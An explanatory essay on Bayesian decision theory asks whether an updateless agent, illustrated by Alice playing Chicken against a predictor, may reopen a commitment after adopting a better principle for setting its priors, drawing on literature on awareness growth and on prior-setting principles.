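# May an agent reopen earlier commitments after adopting better principles for its priors?

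## What does it mean to reopen a commitment because its prior was badly founded?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The usual method is to assign a probability to each possibility and a number, called a utility, to each outcome, then take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. But an agent may choose its starting probabilities badly, by guessing or by following a rule that it would drop if it thought harder. If it has already settled on a plan because those probabilities favoured that plan, it has both the probabilities and the plan to reconsider.

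Macé, Clifton and Kollin raised this problem in a parenthesis in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), which is mainly about agents that commit themselves before some relevant possibility has occurred to them. They remarked that young agents might be "dumb" in another way, because "their priors may be arbitrary or derived from principles that they would not endorse" on reflection. Plausibly, they wrote, such agents should be able to revisit their commitments if they discover new principles for setting priors. They did not address the issue in detail and left it as an open question for future work. In an appendix, they expressed interest in extending their framework to cover the case, but cautioned that reasonable principles of this kind may not exist.

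They had artificial intelligence in mind. In what they call a commitment race, each party to a conflict gains by committing before the other does, so an early AI system with general abilities might adopt a plan before it had thought carefully about much. A human negotiator who announces a final offer based on a hunch is in the same position, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

### Priors and where they come from

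A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking account of the evidence in question. For example, a doctor might give a patient a 1 in 100 chance of having some illness before looking at a test result. That probability is her prior relative to the test result, even if she relied on plenty of earlier evidence to reach it.

When the result does enter, the standard rule is conditionalization, which says that on learning E, the new probability of a hypothesis H should be the old probability of H given E. Someone who rolls a fair die and learns only that the number is even lowers the probability of each odd number to zero and raises that of two, four and six from 1/6 each to 1/3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the preservation of ratios as the essence of the rule. If the evidence rules out neither of two possibilities, and the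 agent thought one twice as probable as the other beforehand, she should still think so afterwards.

The effect of evidence therefore depends on the prior. In the encyclopedia's example, researchers see a hundred ravens in one day, all of them black. Conditionalization alone does not determine whether they should become more confident that the next raven will be black, because some coherent priors lead to more confidence and others lead to the same confidence or less.

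A principle for priors is a rule about which prior to hold. The best-known is the principle of indifference. If an agent knows only that a ball is either red or green, the principle gives each colour a probability of 1/2. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which for them means at least spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends adding norms that constrain the probabilities an agent ends up with once the evidence is in. One such norm requires, roughly, that every hypothesis the agent takes seriously could come to have a high probability.

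This disagreement affects what "badly founded" can mean. An objective Bayesian can call a prior badly founded because it breaks a norm that binds everyone. For a subjective Bayesian, a coherent prior breaks no such norm, so the complaint can only be the agent's own: she no longer endorses the way she got her probabilities. The 2023 wording fits this weaker reading, since it refers to what the agents themselves would endorse, and the weaker reading is enough to raise the question of whether an agent may reopen her earlier commitments.

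Reopening a commitment because its prior was badly founded means reconsidering it after finding that the agent had no good reason for the prior. The agent may have had no principle for choosing a number and used the first one that came to mind, such as 1/20. Or it may have followed a principle such as "treat any behaviour I find strange as rare", and later realised that its sense of strangeness is a poor guide to how often things happen. Neither discovery shows that the number misled the agent, since a groundless guess can be close to the observed frequency and even a careful prior can mislead.

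### Plans, and the ways of being held to them

A policy is a plan that specifies what the agent does in each situation it might meet, such as "If it is raining at eight, take the bus; otherwise walk." A commitment is a policy that the agent has chosen and intends to follow later, as when a commuter adopts the bus rule on Sunday night for the whole week.

A change of prior seems to violate two standards for agents over time. The first is dynamic consistency, which requires that an agent still prefer, when the time comes, to carry out the plan it preferred earlier. A smoker who on Monday prefers to quit on Friday, but on Friday prefers to put it off, is dynamically inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) covers a wider range of problems, in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns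 badly.

An agent is diachronically coherent when its probabilities or preferences at different times fit together as a norm such as conditionalization requires. Suppose that on Monday a farmer thinks rain is 80% probable given a forecast of rain. On Tuesday he hears that forecast, learns nothing else, and thinks rain is 30% probable. Each day's opinion may be coherent on its own, but together they violate conditionalization. An agent who violates it can be vulnerable to a Dutch strategy, a plan for offering the agent bets at different times. The agent considers each bet fair when it is offered, but together the bets guarantee a loss.

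Someone who replaces her prior because she now accepts a better principle changes her probabilities without new evidence to conditionalize on. If the change is large enough, she will also no longer prefer the plan she made. Both standards therefore seem to apply to her, but it would be too quick to conclude that she has done something wrong, because her change of mind has a different cause from the smoker's.

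The question of whether an agent may act on the change arises only if she still can. Macé and colleagues quote an earlier essay on commitment races that uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who turns aside loses face. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins. That driver now has an externally bound commitment, which means she can no longer depart from it. She can regret the commitment or conclude that she should never have made it, but there is no point in asking whether she *may* swerve, because she can't.

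The question is useful only while the agent can still abandon the policy. Many commitments can be abandoned, including some that feel firm, such as a resolution, a promise to oneself or an announced strategy that nothing enforces. An agent that faces a penalty for backing out can still do so, and it can weigh the penalty when it compares its options. Past actions do limit the choice, so Macé and colleagues count a policy as available only if it prescribes what the agent has done so far.

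An agent reopens a commitment when it reconsiders a policy it can still abandon and chooses again, using the prior it now thinks it should have had. It chooses ex ante, from the standpoint before the evidence came in, so it does not simply do whatever its latest evidence favours. It may keep the old policy if that policy is also best by the new prior.

### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor that knows her policy before it moves. The predictor goes first and either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Alice sees its move, then dares or swerves herself. Although the predictor moves first, it is responding to what she will do.

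The normal type of predictor makes its best response to Alice's policy. If she will dare whatever happens, it swerves to avoid a crash. If she would give way to a daring predictor, it dares. Another type, which the paper calls "crazy", dares whatever her policy is. The label also covers predictors that dare by mistake or because they misread her. The paper suggests that a more realistic counterpart would be a bargainer who has made commitments based on an idea of fairness that Alice has not thought of.

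Alice's utility is 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 in a crash. When the predictor swerves, daring gets her the best outcome in the game, so she only needs to compare the policy of always daring with the policy of swerving only when the predictor dares. The prior probability that the predictor is crazy is p.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility |
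|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | It swerves, she dares: 0 | Both dare and crash: −10 | −10p |
| Give way to a daring predictor | It dares, she swerves: −1 | It dares, she swerves: −1 | −1 |

The last column comes from weighting each outcome by its probability. Always daring yields (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10), which is −10p. Giving way yields −1 against either type, so its expected utility is −1 whatever p is. Daring is better when −10p is greater than −1, which means p is below 1/10. Above 1/10 she should plan to give way, and at exactly 1/10 the two policies are equally good.

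Suppose p is 1/20, so that always daring is worth −0.5, and Alice commits to that policy. Then she sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so conditionalizing raises her probability that this one is crazy from 1/20 to 1. She now gets −10 if she dares and −1 if she swerves, so anyone choosing by her current probabilities would swerve.

But a normal predictor can foresee this too. If Alice's policy is to swerve when she sees a dare, every normal predictor will dare, and she will get −1 each time. Although swerving is sensible at the last moment, this policy gives her half a unit less on average than always daring.

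An updateless agent avoids that disadvantage. It chooses the policy that is best by its prior and follows it even after seeing evidence that favours another act. If Alice is updateless and p is 1/20, she dares even when she sees the predictor dare and knows that she is about to crash. By her prior, this happens in one game out of twenty, and in the other nineteen the predictor swerves because her policy is to dare.

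An updateless agent depends unusually heavily on its prior. An agent that conditionalizes and acts on the result can often do well despite a poor prior, because the evidence partly corrects it. Whether Alice began with p at 1/1000 or at 1/2, seeing the predictor dare against her policy would still have raised it to 1. The updateless Alice becomes just as certain, but her certainty doesn't affect what she does. The probability of a crazy predictor affects her decision only through the prior, so if the prior is wrong, no later observation in the game will correct the error. Even a small error can have a large effect. If her prior is 0.09 instead of 0.11, she is committed to crashing into every crazy predictor she meets rather than none.

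Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows the same dependence in a stranger case. UDT, or updateless decision theory, is built on this way of planning. A being called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100; on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. With a fifty-fifty prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. Suppose the agent instead has a prior that gives a 50% chance of finding itself in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to follow the evidence. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent refuses Omega, even when it can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards.

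It is uncertain how often a broad prior would do this. One reader objected that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel the lizards out, and Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, though he still expected many situations in which imagined worlds would outweigh what the agent knew about its own world. His more general point still holds. Setting an updateless agent a decision problem assumes that its prior describes the problem correctly, and a reason that depends on the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust. An updateless agent therefore needs some standard for judging its prior, beyond the fact that the prior is its own.

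Such an agent may accept its standard only after it has committed itself. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent revise its prior and choose its policy again, but its 2023 definition applies only when the agent becomes aware of a new possibility. In a comment on Demski's essay, one of the paper's three authors described the original idea more broadly, saying that the prior could change through new possibilities or through "philosophy", meaning reflection on the principles for setting it. The original idea therefore covers an agent that only reflects, though the 2023 definition does not.

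Let Alice be that agent. She knew from the start that some predictors are crazy, put p at 1/20 because the figure felt about right, and committed herself to always daring on that basis. Since then she has neither met nor heard of any predictors, and no further type has occurred to her. She has only come to think that she should have based her prior on the processes that produce such opponents, which is one of the approaches Macé and colleagues mention, rather than on a feeling. Suppose that this principle gives p = 1/4. Giving way is worth −1 under either prior, but always daring is worth −0.5 under her old prior and −2.5 under her new one. She can still give way. May she change her policy?

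## How does adopting a new principle differ from learning something or thinking of a new possibility?

Whether Alice may change her policy depends partly on whether her new figure of 1/4 is something she learned or a replacement for her prior. An updateless agent sets evidence aside when it chooses a policy, so a figure she learned by observing a predictor would give her no reason to stop daring. If the figure replaces her prior, her old policy is no longer the best one by her current prior. She therefore needs a way to tell these cases apart.

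### Three changes to one table

In an example from Richard Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022), someone wonders about the politics of her friend Jan. She thinks Jan could be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. She might then learn that Jan isn't a conservative. She might instead realise that Jan could be a leftist, which had never occurred to her. Or she might decide that she should not have relied on how easily she could picture Jan in each camp, and adopt the principle of indifference instead. The table gives one possible result of each change.

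| Jan is a | At the start | She learns that Jan isn't a conservative | She thinks of "leftist" | She adopts indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liberal | 3/12 | 3/5 | 3/16 | 1/3 |
| centrist | 2/12 | 2/5 | 2/16 | 1/3 |
| conservative | 7/12 | 0 | 7/16 | 1/3 |
| leftist | no probability | no probability | 4/16 | no probability |

When the agent learns that Jan isn't a conservative, conditionalization removes that possibility and divides the other two probabilities by their total, 5/12, so that they again add up to 1. Jan is still one and a half times as likely to be a liberal as a centrist. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* breaks the rule into two parts: the agent becomes certain of what she has learned, and every probability conditional on it stays the same.

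Thinking of leftists as a possibility is an example of awareness growth. The friend has learned nothing new about Jan, but her table now has a fourth row. If she gives it 1/4 and multiplies each old probability by 3/4, the old rows keep their ratios of 3 to 2 to 7. Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of growth expansion, because she has discovered that her list was incomplete. In refinement, she splits a possibility already on the list. Suppose someone guessing what the local cinema is showing has considered only thrillers and comedies. She expands her list when she realizes the film might be a drama, and she refines it when she starts to distinguish films in easy French from films in difficult French.

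Adopting indifference is principle revision. The friend has the same rows and evidence as before, but she used to think a conservative more than twice as probable as a liberal, and now she thinks them equally probable. Alice made the same kind of change when she went from thinking a normal predictor nineteen times as probable as a crazy one to thinking it three times as probable. Conditionalization could not have produced this change, because she has nothing new to conditionalize on, and conditionalizing on something an agent is already certain of leaves all her probabilities the same.

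### Why conditionalization can't add a row

Conditionalization can't produce the leftist row either, for a different reason. Suppose an agent is certain that X or Y is true, so that P(X or Y) = 1, and Z is incompatible with both. The probabilities of incompatible possibilities can't add up to more than 1, so P(Z) = 0. For any evidence E with a positive probability, P(Z given E) equals P(Z and E) divided by P(E). Since P(Z and E) can't exceed P(Z), P(Z given E) is also 0. A reader raised a case of this form in the discussion of the 2023 post by Macé and colleagues. According to *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021), a hypothesis that someone formulates late has probability 0 in the standard theory and always will.

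Sometimes the agent can't conditionalize. In another version of Alice's game, Macé and colleagues suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She is then certain that any predictor will swerve if her policy is always to dare. When one dares anyway, she has observed an event she gave probability 0, and conditionalizing on it would require dividing by 0.

One proposed remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, a hypothesis meaning "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this helps. They argue that to understand the catch-all, an agent would need to grasp the full set of possibilities and subtract the ones she can describe, but she has no grasp of the full set. In the discussion of the 2023 post, its authors agreed that Alice should include a catch-all, since it might keep her from some bad commitments. But they pointed out that she would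 still have to decide what to do once the specific idea of a crazy predictor occurred to her.

Principle revision doesn't face this obstacle. Alice's probability for a crazy predictor was 1/20. Evidence could have raised it to 1/4, but she had none and raised it for another reason. Conditionalization concerns only evidence, so she can't use it to judge whether that reason is good.

### Keeping the old ratios

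If conditionalization can't govern awareness growth, some other rule might. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013 under the name of reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If P is her probability function beforehand and P⁺ the one afterwards, then for incompatible old hypotheses A and B,

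P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

The leftist column of the table obeys this rule. The rule requires the old possibilities to lose probability in proportion, but it doesn't determine how much the new one should get. It seems reasonable in the leftist case, since merely thinking of a leftist gives little evidence about whether Jan is more likely to be a liberal or a conservative. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), Karni and Vierø at first considered only agents with no beliefs about what they might become aware of, but later extended the approach.

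The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a case in which the rule goes wrong. You are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either the landlord or Bob and give each a probability of 1/2. Bob is a tenant and the landlord is not, so you also give 1/2 to the singer's being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that Bob may share the flat with another tenant, who could be the one singing. The rule requires the old ratios to stay the same, so "the singer is Bob" must remain as probable as "the singer is a tenant". But the probability that the singer is a tenant is now the probability that it is Bob plus the probability that it is the other tenant. The rule can therefore be satisfied only if you give probability 0 to the possibility you just thought of, that the other tenant is singing.

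A defender can restrict the rule to the most specific hypotheses on the old list, here the landlord and Bob. Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. Suppose Jan's friend has used the principle of indifference from the start, giving liberal, centrist and conservative 1/3 each. She then learns to divide liberals into classical liberals and ordoliberals. She still knows nothing about how common any of these views is, so she gives each of the four possibilities 1/4, as she would have at the start if she had known the distinction. Liberal now has probability 1/2 and conservative 1/4, so the ratio between them has changed from 1:1 to 2:1, and she doesn't seem to have been unreasonable.

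The ratios change in this example but the friend's principle stays the same, so a change in ratios isn't enough to identify principle revision. The approach that Macé and colleagues find attractive allows a better test. They suggest that an agent should have principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities it might be aware of. The prior then depends on both the principle and the set of possibilities. Awareness growth changes the set, while principle revision changes the principle. Macé and colleagues allow for both, adding that the principles "may themselves change as the agent reflects".

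Reverse Bayesianism can't govern principle revision. If Jan's friend keeps her three possibilities and every ratio between them, none of the probabilities can change, because they must still add up to 1. The rule would therefore forbid every principle revision. But part of the idea carries over. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the old ratio between two hypotheses should survive when the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them. Likewise, an agent who adopts a new principle has no reason to change probabilities that the principle doesn't bear on. Alice's new view about predictors needn't affect her opinion about tomorrow's weather.

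### What the arguments for conditionalization require

Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalization and asks what each would require of someone whose awareness grows. The arguments come in pairs. In each pair, one argument is about the payoffs of an agent's choices and the other is about the accuracy of her beliefs. All six support conditionalization as the rule for learning, but they support three different rules for awareness growth.

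Arguments by Peter Brown and by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace compare plans for changing one's probabilities. Before any evidence arrives, the agent works out the expected value of each plan, and conditionalizing does best. She can calculate this because each state of the world she considers settles which evidence she would receive in it. The states don't settle which new ideas will occur to her, and she couldn't include those ideas in her description of the states without already having had them. So she can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to awareness growth, and the arguments leave her free to adopt any probabilities she likes. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes.

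David Lewis's argument uses a Dutch strategy, and Pettigrew and R. A. Briggs have given a counterpart about accuracy. In the form of Lewis's argument that Pettigrew uses, the agent is open to a guaranteed loss unless her present probabilities are a weighted average of the ones she might later adopt. He calls this requirement the Weak Reflection Principle. Suppose Jan's friend thinks Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The friend could plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if it occurs to her to divide the left into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she instead divides the right into social and fiscal conservatives. There is no apparent reason for this plan, but it satisfies the principle because 5/12 and 7/12 average to 1/2. Any change would average out with some opposite change, so the principle does little to restrict what she may do when an idea actually occurs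 to her.

The last pair builds on an argument by Dmitri Gallow and doesn't involve plans. The agent uses her old probabilities to evaluate candidates for the new ones. If evidence has ruled out certain states, she stops caring how well she would do in them, and conditionalizing is the best option by her old probabilities. If she has only refined her list of possibilities, she hasn't ruled anything out, so the best option is to keep all her old probabilities. Pettigrew calls this Conservatism and thinks it too strict, since it would forbid the friend to give ordoliberals, classical liberals, centrists and conservatives 1/4 each. If she has expanded her list, her old probabilities no longer cover all the possibilities, so she can't do the calculation and her new probabilities are again unconstrained.

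Gallow's form of argument also gives a definite result for principle revision, which is that Alice should keep 1/20 rather than revise it. Her list of possibilities is the same as before, so she can do the calculation. She has ruled nothing out, so when she evaluates priors using her old one, the old one comes out best.

But the argument works only if the old prior is still a legitimate standard for evaluating the alternatives. Pettigrew calls this its normative authority. He assumes that more than one prior can be rational on the same evidence, so a person's own prior can't get its authority from being more rational than the others. It has authority because she sees the world through it. Grief or illness can make her stop seeing the world that way, and so can reflecting on how she formed her beliefs and noticing that her starting probabilities were arbitrary. Pettigrew thinks no norm then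 prevents her from choosing another rational prior and conditionalizing it on all her evidence.

Alice is in that position. She has withdrawn the authority of her prior of 1/20, so she no longer has to keep it just because it would recommend itself. But Pettigrew's view permits much more than she needs. He holds that no norms govern when a prior should keep its authority, so an agent who dropped a carefully chosen prior on a whim would break no rule, provided that the new prior was also rational. To claim that 1/4 is an improvement on 1/20, Alice needs a standard for comparing principles, and none of the six arguments supplies one. This is less of a problem for people who believe that evidence permits only one rational prior, because they think she should hold that prior at every moment, whatever she thought before, and that moving to it would correct a mistake.

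Awareness growth can also expose a kind of fault in the old probabilities that principle revision doesn't. Suppose Jan's friend gives liberal, centrist and conservative 1/3 each, so that she will pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if Jan is a liberal, and the same for each of the others. If she takes all three bets and Jan falls under one of the three labels, she gets back the £3 she paid. If Jan is a leftist, she loses £3. Once she thinks of leftists, she can see that the three bets together could lose her money and can't make her any. Alice's 1/20 has no such fault, because she gave 19/20 to the only other possibility and her list was complete for the purposes of the game. Her only reason to object to the 1/20 is her new principle.

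More of a prior loses its authority in some cases than in others. Someone who thinks of leftists for the first time has no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos there are. Pettigrew suggests that a probability typically loses its authority when the agent realises that she would now hold a different one had she been aware of the new possibility from the beginning. He states this using ur-priors, hypothetical probabilities held before any evidence, which Christopher Meacham has also used in a theory of choice. The test is easy to adapt to Alice, who can ask what she would now believe had she held her new principle from the beginning.

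### Open-minded Bayesianism

The term "open-minded" comes from a 2016 paper by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, who wanted to let a Bayesian add statistical hypotheses during an inquiry. Sterkenburg and de Heide examine several versions of their method. In the silent version, the agent states all her probabilities on the assumption that one of the hypotheses formulated so far is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, she gives it any probability p between 0 and 1 and multiplies the probability of each earlier hypothesis by 1 − p. The leftist column of the table follows this procedure with p = 1/4.

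In the vocal version, the catch-all hypothesis has a symbol for its prior instead of a numerical value, and each new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all. A hybrid agent proceeds silently while evidence comes in, but draws on the catch-all when someone proposes a new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide treat the catch-all in the hybrid version as a limited reserve. The agent gives the new hypothesis a share of this reserve, then works through the old evidence again with the longer list of hypotheses.

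If a standard Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, then with probability 1 her predictions will approach the true chances as the data accumulate. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once the true hypothesis has joined her list, if there is a finite limit on how many new hypotheses will ever appear. After the last one, she is a standard Bayesian. Without such a limit, the guarantee fails for the silent and hybrid versions of the open-minded Bayesian.

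For example, suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and an agent's list of hypotheses already includes that one. She keeps adding new hypotheses, each giving tails a probability of 1 on the next toss. A silent agent may give each new hypothesis a probability of 0.15 when she adds it. Her probability for tails is then at least 0.15 each time, so it never settles at the true value of 0.1.

The hybrid agent can't keep assigning large priors, because her reserve would run out. But people can design a new hypothesis to fit the data they have already seen. After ten typical tosses of this coin, a hypothesis that gave probability 1 to the exact sequence needs a prior of only a little over 1/200 to reach a probability above 1/10. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an endless supply of such hypotheses can keep the hybrid agent from the truth as well. They repair the method by treating each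 new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent herself did. The old data then give it no advantage, and this, together with the limited reserve, restores a version of the guarantee.

Their theorems concern additions to a list, but much of the reasoning also applies to revising a principle. An agent who revises her principle finitely many times is a standard Bayesian after the last revision, and she has the standard guarantee if her last prior gives the truth positive probability. If she revises without end, she might keep restoring probability to hypotheses that the evidence had discredited. She can also fit a principle to data she has already seen, as people can with a hypothesis, and then count the same data in its favour a second time. These are reasons to be careful about how often and on what grounds one revises, but they don't show that a single revision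 like Alice's is mistaken.

However, the guarantee is less useful to Alice than to an ordinary Bayesian, because it applies to predictions made after updating on the evidence, and she doesn't use those predictions to choose her policy.

### Mathematical facts, arguments and observations

Some changes of probability don't fit any of the three columns of the table. Suppose Alice has always accepted the principle that she should base p on the processes that produce her opponents, but she made an arithmetic mistake. When she corrects it, p goes from 1/20 to 1/4. She is now applying her principle correctly for the first time, but the principle itself hasn't changed, nor has her list, and she has learned nothing about predictors.

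Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, give a formal account of changes like this one. They distinguish learning an event, which eliminates some of the states an agent considers possible, from realising an implication, which need not eliminate any. Their example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which most people rated it more probable that a woman called Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. One explanation is that these people took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Someone who notices this mistake will then count the state in which Linda is both as one in which she is a bank teller. No state has been eliminated, but "Linda is a bank teller" is now true in more of them and so has a higher probability.

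Realising an implication is therefore a fourth kind of change. As in principle revision, the agent receives no new evidence, but she can criticise her old figure by her old principle, so her case for reopening a commitment may be easier to make than Alice's. On a rival description, the agent treats a mathematical claim as uncertain, gives it a prior, and conditionalizes when she sees a proof. An updateless agent would then set the proof aside along with her other evidence. Macé and colleagues list uncertainty about logic as a separate problem from the discovery of new principles.

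A new argument can produce several of these changes at once. Suppose someone tells Alice that her sense of what is strange is a bad guide to what is rare. If he cites a survey of predictors, he is giving her evidence. He may also mention a type of predictor she hadn't thought of, or point out that two of her beliefs don't fit together. If she is persuaded solely by the claim that a feeling of strangeness is no basis for a prior, she has revised her principle. To separate these changes, she can ask which parts of his argument would still persuade her if she set aside everything he had told her about actual predictors.

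The parts can be hard to separate, as another example from Steele and Stefánsson shows. You believe that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate simple language with thrillers. It then occurs to you for the first time that films differ in how difficult their language is. You conclude that tonight's film is probably in simple language, and therefore more likely to be a thriller than you had thought. A critic might say that you have only drawn a conclusion you should have drawn before. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of the materials for the inference but lacked a necessary link until you became aware of language difficulty. On their account, you have both become aware of something new and drawn an inference that depended on it.

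Observations can also prompt a change of principle. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) covers a parallel case, in which an agent becomes aware of a proposition by learning that it is true, and divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the proposition and then conditionalizes on it. The same division works for principles. If seeing a predictor dare leads Alice to reconsider how she sets priors, she can first work out the prior that her new principle supports and then conditionalize it on what she saw. If she is updateless, her policy should depend only on the first step. For example, if her new principle is indifference between normal and crazy predictors, she chooses her policy with p = 1/2, even though conditionalizing on the dare, given her policy of always daring, would take p to 1.

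This division is convincing only if the observation prompted the new principle without being the reason for it. An agent who sees a predictor dare and then decides that the right principle is whichever one makes crazy predictors common has used the evidence to choose her prior. She should ask whether she would have accepted the principle if someone had explained it to her before the game. Even if she would have, getting a new idea may itself give her information. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of something is informative in many situations. If Alice thinks of crazy predictors only because one has just dared, having the idea is already a sign that she is facing one.

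### Separating evidence from reflection

The person who wrote the earlier essay on commitment races raised a more general form of this difficulty in the comments on the 2023 post. To reconstruct the prior it should have had, an agent must "scrub away" its empirical evidence and keep what it has worked out by reasoning alone. He questioned whether the two kinds of evidence are distinct enough to separate in this way. He also suspected that the proposal would solve only the empirical half of the problem, since agents can still race to commit while their reasoning is incomplete.

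One of the post's authors replied with an example of what the critic might have in mind. Suppose an agent becomes aware of a mathematical proposition and learns a proof of it at the same moment. An open-minded agent should ask what probability it would have given the proposition at the outset, but nobody knows how to set priors for mathematical propositions. The author accepted that this was a problem, but said that it affected every decision theory that relies on such priors, not just open-minded updatelessness.

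The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that agents can separate the two kinds of evidence, and they must do so more often under a theory that lets them revise their principles. A good principle for priors usually depends partly on experience. Alice's new principle, for example, is to consider the processes that produce her opponents, and she knows about those processes from experience.

However, she doesn't need to forget all of that. Her prior is relative to one piece of evidence, the predictor's move, just as the doctor's prior is relative to the test result. She can keep her general knowledge and still choose from the standpoint she had before the predictor moved. In the case described, she hasn't met any predictors yet, so there is nothing she needs to forget. The objection is much stronger against an agent that rethinks its principle only after watching a predictor dare, because it may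 be unable to tell whether it would have accepted the new principle without having seen that.

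## Can one principle for priors be better than another?

Alice wants to replace a hunch with a principle, but she hasn't shown that the principle is an improvement. If it is merely different, she has no more reason to reopen her commitment than if she had abandoned the number 1/20 on a whim. The best-known principles for priors are indifference, maximum entropy and simplicity, and none of them is obviously the right one.

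### Indifference and the choice of a list

Macé and colleagues use the principle of indifference as an example, though they admit it is unrealistic. If Alice accepts the principle, she assigns a probability of 1/2 each to normal and crazy predictors. Always daring then has an expected value of −5, so she should plan to give way.

But "crazy" covers several sorts of predictor. Some might prefer to crash, perhaps because an evolutionary process gave them that preference. Others might not want to crash but have committed to daring before they considered Alice's policy. If she lists these separately, she has three possibilities and gives each 1/3, so the probability of a crazy predictor rises to 2/3 even though she has learned nothing about predictors. She may even have known the distinction all along and not thought it worth listing.

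Alice should give way on either of these lists, but a different list can reverse the decision. Suppose she sorts normal predictors into ten groups by the method they use to predict her, and leaves the crazy predictors as one group. Indifference over the eleven possibilities gives p = 1/11, just below the threshold of 1/10.

| Alice's list | Probability of a crazy predictor | Value of always daring | Better policy |
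|---|---|---|---|
| normal; crazy | 1/2 | −5 | give way |
| normal; crazy by preference; crazy by prior commitment | 2/3 | −6.67 | give way |
| ten kinds of normal; crazy | 1/11 | −0.91 | always dare |

A defender of indifference can reply that the ten methods are irrelevant, since all normal predictors make the same moves. That is a sensible reason to prefer the shortest list, but it relies on a judgment about which differences matter, which indifference doesn't supply. Once Alice has a rule for choosing the list, that rule determines her prior as much as indifference does.

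### Maximum entropy and the choice of constraints

The physicist E. T. Jaynes championed the principle of maximum entropy, which extends the principle of indifference to agents who already know something. It requires an agent to adopt the prior with the greatest entropy among those that fit what she knows. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is greatest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one possibility has probability 1.

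Suppose Alice knows that exactly one predictor in five is crazy but doesn't know how many of the crazy ones act from preference and how many from prior commitment. Maximum entropy assigns probability 4/5 to normal predictors and 1/10 to each sort of crazy predictor. Splitting the crazy group no longer changes p, because her knowledge fixes it at 1/5. If she knows nothing about the proportions, the principle reduces to indifference and she has to choose a list again.

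It is often unclear what should count as a constraint. Alice probably has no census of predictors, but she might have a record of games against players who always dared, in which one predictor in five dared back. If she treats that frequency as a constraint, she gets p = 1/5 whether the record covers five games or five thousand. Yet one dare in five games is weak evidence that p is above 1/10. She has to judge how far to trust the record before she can apply the principle, and a prior was supposed to help her make that kind of judgment.

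### Simplicity and the choice of a language

A preference for simple hypotheses avoids giving every hypothesis on a list the same probability. In one common version, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra symbol needed to describe it. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

Whether the normal or the crazy predictor has the simpler rule depends on the language used to describe the same behaviour. Suppose one language has basic words for the two moves, "dare" and "swerve". The crazy predictor's rule is then "dare", and the normal predictor's rule is "swerve if Alice will always dare, otherwise dare". Another language has the basic words "suit", for whichever move gives the predictor the better outcome against Alice's policy, and "spite", for the other move. In that language, the normal predictor's rule is "suit", and the crazy predictor's rule is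 "spite if Alice will always dare, otherwise suit".

If the longer rule takes four more symbols than the shorter one, it is one-sixteenth as probable. Alice gets p = 16/17 in the first language and p = 1/17 in the second. She should give way if she thinks in terms of moves and always dare if she thinks in terms of suit and spite.

Defenders of simplicity standardly reply that anyone can translate between two such languages with a manual of fixed length, so the lengths of descriptions differ by a limited amount, and enough evidence will outweigh the difference. This helps an agent that acts on its updated probabilities, but not an updateless Alice. She might prefer the first language because moves are more natural categories than suit and spite. Macé and colleagues mention naturalness alongside simplicity, but she would then have to defend her view of what is natural. They also warn that a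 procedure for setting priors over any set of possibilities would often require too much computation to carry out.

### What "better" could mean

For a subjective Bayesian, coherence is the only requirement on a prior. An incoherent agent is vulnerable to a set of bets that guarantees a loss, or has probabilities that are less accurate than some alternative however things turn out. Neither problem arises for a prior of 1/20 or 1/4. A subjectivist can still call 1/4 better in a limited sense, because it fits Alice's other opinions, such as her view that feelings are a bad guide to frequencies. But an agent with different opinions could move from 1/4 to 1/20 and just as fairly call that an improvement.

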